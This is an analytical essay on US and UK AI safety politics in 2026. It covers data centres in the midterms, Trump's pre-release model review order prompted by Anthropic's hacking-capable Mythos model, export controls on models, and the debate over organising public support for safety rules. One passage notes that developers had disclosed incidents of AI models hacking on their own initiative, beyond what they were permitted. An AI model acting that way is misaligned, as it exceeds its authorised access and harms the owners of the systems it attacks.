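Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, more than all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races, presumably because they expected the issue to move votes. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his campaign against Husted. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had also run on hard-line positions.

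Trump wrote in August that a community would have no reason to refuse data centres unless it wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87 per cent) had booster scores. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, because if that share was similar, the losers' records on AI would not help explain their defeats.

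CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls showing that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

AI ranks much lower when voters must choose one top issue than when they can name several major factors. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 people in all 50 states, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Less than a third chose any other subject, including health care and the war with Iran. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption". He thought data centres hurt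 Republicans because builders got tax breaks while voters paid higher electricity bills.

The national swing toward Democrats makes any separate effect of AI hard to measure. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, Yglesias (2026) notes that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public polls had suggested. *Election Night 2026* (2026), a memo from The Bench, a group that supports Democratic candidates, says James Talarico did 25.5 points better in the Texas Senate race than his party did in 2024. Swings of that size could have defeated many Republicans whatever their views on AI.

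Leaders of Turning Point, a conservative group whose candidates also did badly, blamed the Iran war and pointed out that many Republicans without their backing had lost by similar margins, as quoted in Political Wire's *Turning Point USA Bet On the Midterms and Lost* (2026). Testing the same defence for AI boosters would require comparing them with other Republicans in similar districts. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, sees the influence of data centres in a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district, but one district cannot settle the question.

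People on each side read the result as support for what they already believed. Slade and colleagues told politicians to "regulate data centers or lose hard". Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Before the vote, Leading the Future had described its purpose as building a bench of "pro-innovation champions", and by that standard its wins in safe seats still count as successes.

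*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, distinguishes between AI's role in the campaign, its role in voters' decisions, and the effect on policy debates already under way. The distinction is useful because AI was plainly prominent in the campaign, but its influence on the choice between candidates is much less certain, even though voters who were asked a direct question about data centres answered it clearly.

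### What the new Congress has promised

The Democrats' firmest promise is to investigate. Senator Edward Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as quoted in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Democrats can do this from January, because a committee majority can usually issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. A new law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

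Individual members have promised more. El-Sayed wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lasher wants a moratorium on data centres. The party has not agreed on a common AI bill.

By early December 2026, no election result had saved or restored an AI safety policy. The new members of Congress had not yet taken their seats, and the local votes of 3 November changed rules on land and electricity, not AI safety. Colorado voters elected Manny Rutinel to the House, with help from Public First. He had sponsored the state's 2024 AI Act, which legislators replaced with a weaker law less than six months before the election.

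## The return of federal model review in 2026

On 2 June 2026, five months before the midterms, Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He had revoked Order 14110 sixteen months earlier as an obstacle to innovation, and he still said he opposed regulation. The new order followed one company's announcement, which had alarmed his Treasury secretary.

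### What Mythos could do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker does not yet know about. By the time SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on Trump's order, Anthropic had counted thousands of vulnerabilities found by the model. Such a model could help a hospital find and repair weak points in its own systems, or help a criminal shut the hospital down. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon offered a similar model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to a select group.

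*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the alarm in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the leaders of large financial firms. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Advocates in 2023 had asked officials to prepare for models that did not yet exist, whereas Bessent was dealing with an existing model whose likely targets included banks.

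The government already had a small system to build on. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, test their models for national security risks before release. Safety advocates had won the institute in 2023, and it was already doing a voluntary version of what the White House now planned.

### Three hours before the ceremony

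The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the president that morning without telling other officials. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, Axios reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk publicly disputed reports that he had pressed Trump to shelve the order, PYMNTS noted.

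Semafor reported that the callers had allies among the vice president's staff and among officials at the National Economic Council, although Hassett had floated licensing. OpenAI supported the order. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

The leaked text of the May draft made participation voluntary, as Frazier and Rozenshtein point out, and expressly ruled out a licensing system. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* nonetheless describes the draft as requiring companies to hand over their models 90 days in advance. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licence in practice. Even if it stayed voluntary, a 90-day review would make companies that joined release their models later than rivals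 that stayed out. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models within three months, so officials could have had several long reviews running at once.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefits were worth these costs. They also warned that without an order, officials would still get access to models, but through private deals with no settled terms.

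Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he could not put the matter off indefinitely. He approved a revised text on the evening of 1 June and signed it the next day, without the ceremony. The revision cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which was enough for Sacks to drop his opposition, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Little else changed. The calls therefore delayed the policy by twelve days and shortened the review, but they did not make a compulsory system voluntary.

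### How the review is meant to work

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Order 14409) told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, to design a framework within 60 days. The NSA, the government's code-breaking agency, runs a classified test of how well a model can hack and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to use it next.

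Suppose a company wants to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. It would give the government access at the start of September. From October, the banks and power companies would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The order sets no date for releasing it to everyone else. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days of review come before release to trusted partners, whose privileged access could last indefinitely, although many news reports described the review as coming before public release.

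Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licensing or permit system. The order names no statute, and Just Security argues that a compulsory version would quickly have failed in court without one. CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice because the leading developers already submitted models for testing.

### Two models off the market

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went much further. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version that Anthropic sold to the public. The bureau, which had surveyed AI companies for Biden in 2024, was now using its power to control exports of sensitive technology. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries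 could get around Fable's restrictions on finding software flaws.

Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it could not check the nationality of every user. Officials later made an exception for an undisclosed list of trusted partners and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). Commerce had acted before the new review could have started, and the order gave it only a consulting role in that review.

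The newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration acted more out of hostility to the model's maker, Anthropic, than out of fear of the model. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the company refused to drop contract limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration's allies denied any connection. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how it had acted in this case.

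On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that OpenAI complied but did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

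### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its deadline for the framework at the start of August but would not disclose the contents or which companies had seen them. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. Groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

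Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of presidential power, sued for the documents on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that officials had to provide. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The emails begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were approving lists of users five weeks before they finished the framework for approving them.

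The government argues that disclosing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the lists of partners come from confidential customer lists. Some secrecy about the test makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that officials could keep the tests secret and still publish the level of ability that triggers a review. Export rules for computer chips already use public thresholds of this kind.

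### Order 14110 and the 2026 system

| | Order 14110, 2023 | The 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No statute named in the order; export controls for the June action |
| Duty on companies | Compulsory reports, including safety test results | Voluntary access to models |
| Threshold | Public: 10²⁶ operations in training, 10²³ for biological models | Classified test of hacking ability |
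| Risks | Cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| Main agencies | Commerce, with guidance from NIST | NSA, Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency |
| Publicity | Rules public, reports confidential | Framework and partners secret |
| Power to stop a release | None | None in the order; Commerce used export controls in June |

Trump restored the principle that the government should know what a powerful model can do before its release. Biden's order gave officials a company's own account of its tests, but the new framework goes further in one respect by letting them use the model themselves. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls Biden's requirements small by comparison. The Center is sympathetic to Biden, but it was the Trump administration that forced models off the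 market.

Trump did not restore the duty to report, and his new order covers only hacking. Unlike Biden's order, Trump's test would not cover a model that is poor at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. CAISI's separate agreements address national security more broadly, so its staff may still examine such a model if the developer agrees.

Loss of control over AI is missing too. The NSA's test measures how well a model can hack when asked, not whether it would hack without permission. The Center for American Progress notes that by the time the framework was ready, developers had disclosed many incidents of AI models hacking on their own initiative.

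### Whether it amounts to licensing

A licensing system normally makes it illegal for a company to release a product without permission. Order 14409 does not require permission, so on paper a developer could ignore the government's concerns and release a model after the 30 days. The export controls come from a separate power that concerns foreign access.

Critics with different politics still call the federal review licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, argues that the June action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order, and said in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the prediction had been confirmed by the end of the month. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought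 the restrictions on GPT-5.6 showed that the policy reached beyond Anthropic.

The critics are mostly right about June and July. OpenAI asked for a broad launch, waited and got approval, which is how a licence works. But it had agreed to wait, and nobody has established what would have happened if it had refused. The case would be clearer if a company had refused such a request, released its model and then faced a penalty. The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the finished framework reduced the pressure on companies or made it routine.

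Sacks had warned that voluntary review would become licensing, and within a month something like that had happened. But Commerce restricted Anthropic's models under a power it already had, and could have done so even if Trump had never signed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that cancelling the order would leave companies with improvised, private dealings, but companies ended up with those even though Trump signed it.

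### Why Trump acted

The timing suggests that Mythos prompted the return of federal review. Trump had governed for more than a year without a review system, even though most Americans wanted tighter AI rules. He had one within two months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. Public unease, as measured by Pew, had barely risen in the meantime.

Even with a dangerous capability, someone in government still had to act. Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. Its first priority is defending government and military networks. Trump followed it three days later with a national security memorandum on AI, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. He had issued no comparable order after earlier warnings about biological weapons. Banks could see a direct threat from Mythos, and Bessent's job as Treasury secretary included listening to them.

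China gave Trump reasons for and against review. He stopped the May order because he feared losing ground to Chinese companies, and his Commerce Department restricted Anthropic because it feared foreign adversaries. There is less sign of pressure from allies. Before the signing, the question about them was whether a 90-day review would stop companies from sharing models with friendly governments that wanted to run their own tests.

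The companies were divided. OpenAI backed the May draft and also wanted Washington to create compulsory evaluations. Just Security suspects that large developers saw an advantage in a review they could help design, because officials would endorse them as responsible while smaller rivals struggled to get in. This would explain OpenAI's support for the order, but it fits poorly with Altman's dismay at the delay to GPT-5.6. By the end of June, some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

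Of the causes, voters and the coming elections are the hardest to assess. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement urged him to make testing compulsory. Axios described Trump as balancing light regulation against growing hostility to AI, including in his own party. His aides may have had that hostility in mind when they told him he could not keep waiting, but the two officials who described the conversation did not mention voters.

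The order looks like a poor attempt to please voters. Trump postponed a voluntary system after Bannon's group had asked for a compulsory one, then signed an order with a shorter review. He gave up a ceremony that would have shown voters he was acting, and his officials kept the framework secret through the campaign. CSIS judged that the order left the administration at odds with most of the public. Fear of a backlash may have helped get the order signed, although there is no direct evidence of this. It did not make the review stricter.

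### What access won, and what it lost

Order 14409 is a strong counterexample to the claim that only a public constituency can secure AI safety policy. Trump had campaigned against Biden's order and his party controlled Congress, yet a convincing demonstration and a few senior officials were enough for him to adopt a version of pre-release review, with no organised membership behind it. The closest thing to outside pressure was Bannon's letter, whose signatories were public figures writing to a president they knew.

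The return of federal review is weaker evidence that the safety movement's own lobbying of insiders worked. Trump's order restored only the part of the 2023 agenda that bankers and intelligence officials already cared about. The advocates can claim some credit for CAISI, whose testing agreements were the template for the review. But Trump's officials would have seen those agreements as much less urgent if Anthropic had not built Mythos.

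Opponents could use the same access. Sacks no longer held his White House post, but he could reach the president before the officials who had written the order could defend it. Only Trump's agreement mattered, so changing Trump's mind was enough to override everyone else, at least for twelve days.

### How easily the review could end

The next president could revoke Order 14409 with a signature, and like Biden's order, it gives nobody a right to sue to enforce it. Officials could also let the system lapse without revoking the order. If the NSA stopped testing models, few people outside the companies and the government would know, because the list of tested models is secret.

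GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's order created, began on 14 July without any new law behind it. In its September court filing, Protect Democracy (2026) said that GOLD EAGLE depended on existing legal protections that Congress was still debating and that were due to expire at the end of that month.

The reviewers are losing some of their independence from the president. In late September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", and CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to work under Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described concern about the centre's independence after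 the White House asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A president who controls the testers can weaken a review without formally ending it, or make it harsher for a company he dislikes.

The review benefits a few trusted partners, who can repair their systems before attackers can use a new model. They have more to lose if it ends than anyone had under Order 14110. But Anthropic and OpenAI were offering early access before Trump signed the order, so partners might keep this benefit without the review, and the flaws they have already fixed will stay fixed even if the order is revoked.

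The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law that would let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to challenge the decision in court. Until Congress acts, a new president could drop the voluntary review and still have the export powers that Commerce used on 12 June.

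## The argument over whether to build a public constituency

Since early 2025, AI safety advocates have argued about whether they were wrong to leave voters out. Most of them accept that the inside game won policies that a new government could easily undo, but they disagree about the remedy. The case for organising the public rests on four premises:

1. Governments reversed what advocates had won in 2023 and 2024.
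2. Reversal cost politicians little because nobody had organised to punish them for it.
3. An organised public would have raised that cost enough to change the outcome.
4. Advocates could have organised such a public in time, without endangering the gains themselves.

The argument needs all four, and critics have attacked each of them.

### How much governments reversed

The losses of early 2025 look smaller from the end of 2026. The American institute still tests models, though under another name, the British one has grown, and Trump has brought back a form of pre-release review. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published in December 2024, Leicht had already called the institutes the main success of the period. He argued that few people oppose founding a testing body, whereas binding rules unite the affected companies in opposition.

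Leicht thought advocates should have spent those years building the institutes, funding them and securing them in law, and waited to seek binding rules until the dangers were easier to see. A rule against a future danger creates paperwork immediately, before anyone can feel its benefits. Repeated warnings can also harm the people who give them. He says some officials came away from briefings on AI-designed pathogens more alarmed than the evidence justified, and advocates lost credibility when later studies found little current risk.

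Events have partly proved him right. Governments mostly kept the institutes, and when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the Treasury in 2026, the American institute already had testing agreements for the new review to build on. But the work that survived was voluntary, and governments reversed the binding rules and the diplomacy. The one compulsory duty on companies ended with Order 14110, and the governments that met in Seoul never produced their risk thresholds. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the G7's statement on AI in the summer of 2025 did not contain the word "safety".

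### Why reversal cost so little

Trump could revoke Order 14110 without Congress, and that may be enough to explain why doing so caused him little political harm. On the same day he revoked an order that had strengthened Medicaid, which has tens of millions of beneficiaries, and that caused him no obvious harm either. Supporters of building a public constituency can reply that revoking the order left Medicaid itself in place. When Congress cut the programme that July, Republicans delayed the new work requirements in most states until after the midterm elections, which suggests that they feared a backlash from the people affected.

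Leicht gave a fuller explanation in February 2025, arguing that politicians prioritise a cause if voters demand it, if it belongs to a major party's programme, or if both parties can pass it quietly without giving up much. AI safety met none of these conditions. It did well in polls but was "no vote winner yet". Republicans had a reason to attack it because they associated it with Biden, while Democrats had not adopted it and had little reason to defend it or to revive it when they next won.

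He traced the lack of public support to an early decision by the AI safety field's leaders to persuade elites. Much of the field grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its organisations and arguments suited persuading elites, he wrote, and would be hard to adapt for a mass audience. This is a good explanation of why so few people complained in January 2025, but it does not show that complaints would have stopped a president who had promised the repeal and needed nobody's vote to carry it out.

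### Whether organised voters would have changed the outcome

Even Leicht thinks public anger is good at blocking policies. Leicht observes in *Seductive Salience* that the musicians, state officials and Bannon listeners who defeated the ban on state AI laws only had to dislike the ban, not agree about AI. They agree much less about what Congress should pass instead.

Defending a policy also means preventing something, so this point helps the people he disagrees with. But the ban needed senators' votes, and its opponents could try to persuade senators one by one, while the repeal of Executive Order 14110 required no vote. An organised public would have done more to protect a statute or a finished Commerce Department rule than an executive order.

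Leicht's larger worry is that public attention makes policy unpredictable. He expects that once voters care about AI and jobs, they will blame AI for every kind of unemployment, and support for AI rules will rise and fall with the economy and with the popularity of the politicians who take up the subject. His example is Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing members of Congress who adopted AI safety arguments in 2026. He thinks they would have turned against AI companies anyway, because they already campaigned against powerful corporations. He also thinks their bill is too imprecise to make AI safer.

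Public anger could produce a bad law, and how much that risk matters depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. It matters more to people who believe existing rules are modest but useful than to people who expect a catastrophe under those rules and so have little to lose. Leicht accepts that the second group will take the risk.

He would rather keep the most technical questions away from public attention for now. He expects the complaint that this is undemocratic, and answers that elected representatives should have a chance to produce a body of work that voters can then judge. But voters can judge the work only if they can see it. The companies' reports under Biden's order were confidential, and Trump's officials have refused to publish the framework for their review.

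### Who would join, and what they would ask for

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, that a mass movement would do harm. Movements hold together around fixed demands, such as leaving the European Union, but useful demands on AI change with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, he writes, their demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Members who had marched for it might have seen any change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can all see the number of deaths, but nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI rule has prevented.

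He also expects newcomers to take over such a movement, because most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, children or the power of technology companies, and these worries make better slogans than loss of control.

His third objection is that an organised movement would look manufactured. Senators took the anger over the proposed ban on state AI laws seriously because they believed it was genuine. If safety funders had built up the opposition beforehand, he argues, supporters of the ban could have dismissed even the genuine part as paid for. The record does not quite support this, since Americans for Responsible Innovation had organised much of the opposition and the ban still failed. But the group worked mostly through organisations that already had members, which is close to what Leicht recommends. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against AI-made sexual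 images of children, because it speaks for particular people about a particular harm.

Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, sees the danger in failing to organise. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not safety advocates take part, and that whichever groups have organised will shape the result. He wants protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, issues he calls "symptoms" of companies that answer to nobody. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must reach it by "side roads". Both have a point about numbers, since a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew an estimated few dozen to a couple of hundred people.

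It is less clear that people who joined for other reasons would have defended the safety rules. Biden's order covered discrimination as well as safety reports, but when Trump revoked it, Accountable Tech complained about fraud and housing discrimination, not about the loss of the safety reports. For an alliance to work, each group would have had to promise in advance to defend the provisions the others cared about.

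### Time, and the danger to the gains

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly. But Transformer notes that twenty years passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the ban on the trade, and about thirty more before slavery ended in the British colonies. Biden's Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. Advocates who started on the day he signed it could have succeeded only by winning over unions, churches and other bodies that already had members, as the hunters did when they stopped the sale of federal land.

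A public campaign could also have damaged the policy gains as it grew. The British testing deal depended on the goodwill of companies that a mass movement would probably have attacked. But Charbel, who prefers insider advocacy, reports a colleague's objection that outside pressure may have created the opportunities insiders used. He partly agrees, because press coverage of AI risk made many officials easier to approach.

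Another commenter on Charbel's essay raised a problem that insiders seldom discuss in public. People outside the room don't see a bad private briefing, so they can't criticise it, and an adviser who needs to stay welcome has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. Charbel himself says that an adviser who never explains the risks becomes a sycophant.

Violence is the most serious danger. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him saying that burning down AI laboratories would be a proper reaction to the AI race. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public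 would reasonably want the work shut down.

Transformer argues that decades of climate activism have not led to comparable violence against oil executives, and that organising gives angry people something better to do. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says militants can help moderates or hurt them. Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular, but her organisation credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, and says more moderate groups used that attention to win policy changes. Leicht replies that moderates benefit only when people can tell them apart from the militants. He doubts people could do this in AI safety, where the same funders might support both.

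### Briefing legislators in large numbers

ControlAI, the London group that criticised the Paris summit's draft statement, tries to reach politicians without waiting for a mass movement. Its staff write to legislators who have never heard of them, explain the risk of human extinction in person, and ask them to publicly sign a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, says in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that persuasion is "literally the easiest step". In his experience, most politicians have never been told about the danger because other advocates were too worried about respectability to tell them.

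By 5 May 2026, 125 British politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Only about three staff members did the parliamentary work, over sixteen months. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares this with earlier British campaigns. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

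| Campaign | Aim | Politicians signed up | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | Two debates in the Lords; a proposed amendment |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About a year | Contributed to the referendum |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 5½ years | No law |
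| The Big Ask, 2005 | Binding climate targets | 412 | 3½ years | Climate Change Act 2008 |

The Big Ask asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which is a small commitment, but it also got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and polls showing that 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. Both campaigns helped to change the law, and both had far more support outside Parliament than ControlAI has. ControlAI's supporters have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, but according to the comparison these led to only five to ten signatures. Most of the other signatures came from meetings.

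Critics doubt that a signature means much. One commenter on Alfour's essay counted 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories at that time, searched for what five of them had said about AI, and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Another said that signing a vague statement is different from passing a law that stops companies from making money. Alfour answered that he wants politicians to take a series of public steps, each harder than the last.

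Some politicians have gone further. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment to the government's cyber security bill, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order a data centre or AI system to shut down in an emergency. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, is leading ControlAI's campaign to have AI recognised as a security threat (Ahmed 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). But the signatories asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules, and in December the business secretary rejected a new AI law.

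Briefing legislators might have done more against the reversals of early 2025 than it has done to win a law. An informed MP could have made Peter Kyle explain why he was dropping work on bias, or asked what had become of the Seoul thresholds. But ControlAI began its briefings only in the last months of 2024. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 legislators in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

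### Whether campaigning makes a policy partisan

Felix de Simone, a US organiser for PauseAI, wants a movement that both parties can join, because he has watched climate policy divide them. He told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

However, the advocates' low profile did not keep AI policy from becoming partisan. Republicans attacked Biden's order even though it had hardly any organised public support.

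The most direct evidence comes from experiments. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested how people in several countries responded to rival political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less willing to take part in political action. They also reduced support for the most extreme petitions, so opinion became less polarised. This should reassure people who fear a partisan split over AI, but it is a problem for those who want to organise mass protests. However, the messages were about the economy rather than dangerous models, and an experiment cannot reproduce the effect of party leaders repeating a message for years.

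Opinion in the United States has begun to divide, as liberals have grown more worried that AI could end humanity and conservatives have not. Campaigners may not have caused this divide, since Trump's closeness to the technology industry gave liberals a new reason for suspicion. In August 2025, Leicht argued in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans would find it hard to turn against AI because doing so would split their alliance with right-wing technology investors, who are also donors.

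British politicians have not divided in the same way. The eleven MPs who backed Sobel's amendment came from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, and ranged from John McDonnell on the left to Desmond Swayne on the right. But British parties have not yet fought an election over AI, which makes agreement easier.

The evidence so far suggests that a policy becomes more partisan when one party enacts it and takes the credit than when advocates campaign for it. Campaigners can still make a policy more partisan by choosing allies from only one side. Leicht wrote in 2024 that safety advocates joined a broad alliance to save the EU's AI Act from collapse and then shared the blame for provisions they had not asked for.

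### What the other routes cost

A public constituency is one way to protect a policy. Advocates have four others, and each would require them to give something up.

The best chance to write these gains into statute came in 2024, with the bipartisan bills to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent. Advocates would probably have had to accept an institute without compulsory powers, since no leading developer was campaigning for compulsory reports.

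In June 2026, a draft by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte offered federal safety rules and money for CAISI, but only in exchange for preemption of many state laws. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that the safety gains were real and criticizes leading safety groups for rejecting the draft outright. One advertisement against it showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht blames the alliance that had defeated the ban on state laws in 2025. In his view, unions, children's safety groups and populists would never trade state laws for rules on extreme risks, so the safety groups that relied on them could not do so either. He admits that the draft would probably have failed anyway. A LawAI commentary defends the state laws, arguing that nobody should give them up without reason to expect something better from Congress.

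Leicht's own record on state legislation is mixed. In 2024 he predicted that opponents of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would be more effective next time, and in early 2025 he advised advocates not to prepare for another such fight. Three states have since passed safety laws.

Leicht says bipartisan fit "has to be bought". To win over both parties, advocates would have to drop policies that Republicans dislike, and they might lose allies who want rules on discrimination or labour. In February 2025, he found advocates discussing new names far more than what they would give up.

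A group that relies on one party can lose members when that party loses seats. The Conservative Environment Network, a group of Conservative MPs, had more than 130 members at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election, when the party lost most of its seats. The group's appeal within the party held steady, with about 37 per cent of Conservative MPs as members at its peak and about 40 per cent of the 121 who remained after the election.

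In *The Flood*, Leicht proposes many separate safety organisations, each belonging to a different political camp, so that no opponent can attack them all at once. He hopes employees of AI companies, who were about to become rich as their employers went public, will fund them. Advocates would lose their common message, and some groups would oppose each other in Congress. Leicht would accept that because he thinks nobody yet knows which safety policy is best. His critics answer that spreading the money across many groups could leave each too weak to win.

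Tying policy to security agencies has the best record. It helped both institutes survive and led to Trump's 2026 order. In return, advocates gave up the British work on bias, public scrutiny of the American review, and any test in that review of whether a model might escape human control. They may also have to stop objecting to an AI race with China, which security officials tend to see as a reason for their work.

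A reader of Leicht's February essay quoted a historical study to compare this with the scientists who campaigned in the 1950s to ban nuclear tests. Those scientists found they had to support the nuclear deterrent to have any influence. Because they relied on their expertise, other scientists with equal credentials could cast doubt on the ban by disagreeing. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests.

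Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests more broadly that advocates look for proposals that "genuinely" serve goals a government already has, such as economic growth or preparing for a crisis. Her examples include using AI to develop vaccines, which would also help against AI-designed diseases. She wants advocates to prepare other policies for when interest returns. Until then, they would have to set aside any policy that only makes AI safer, including limits on the most powerful models.

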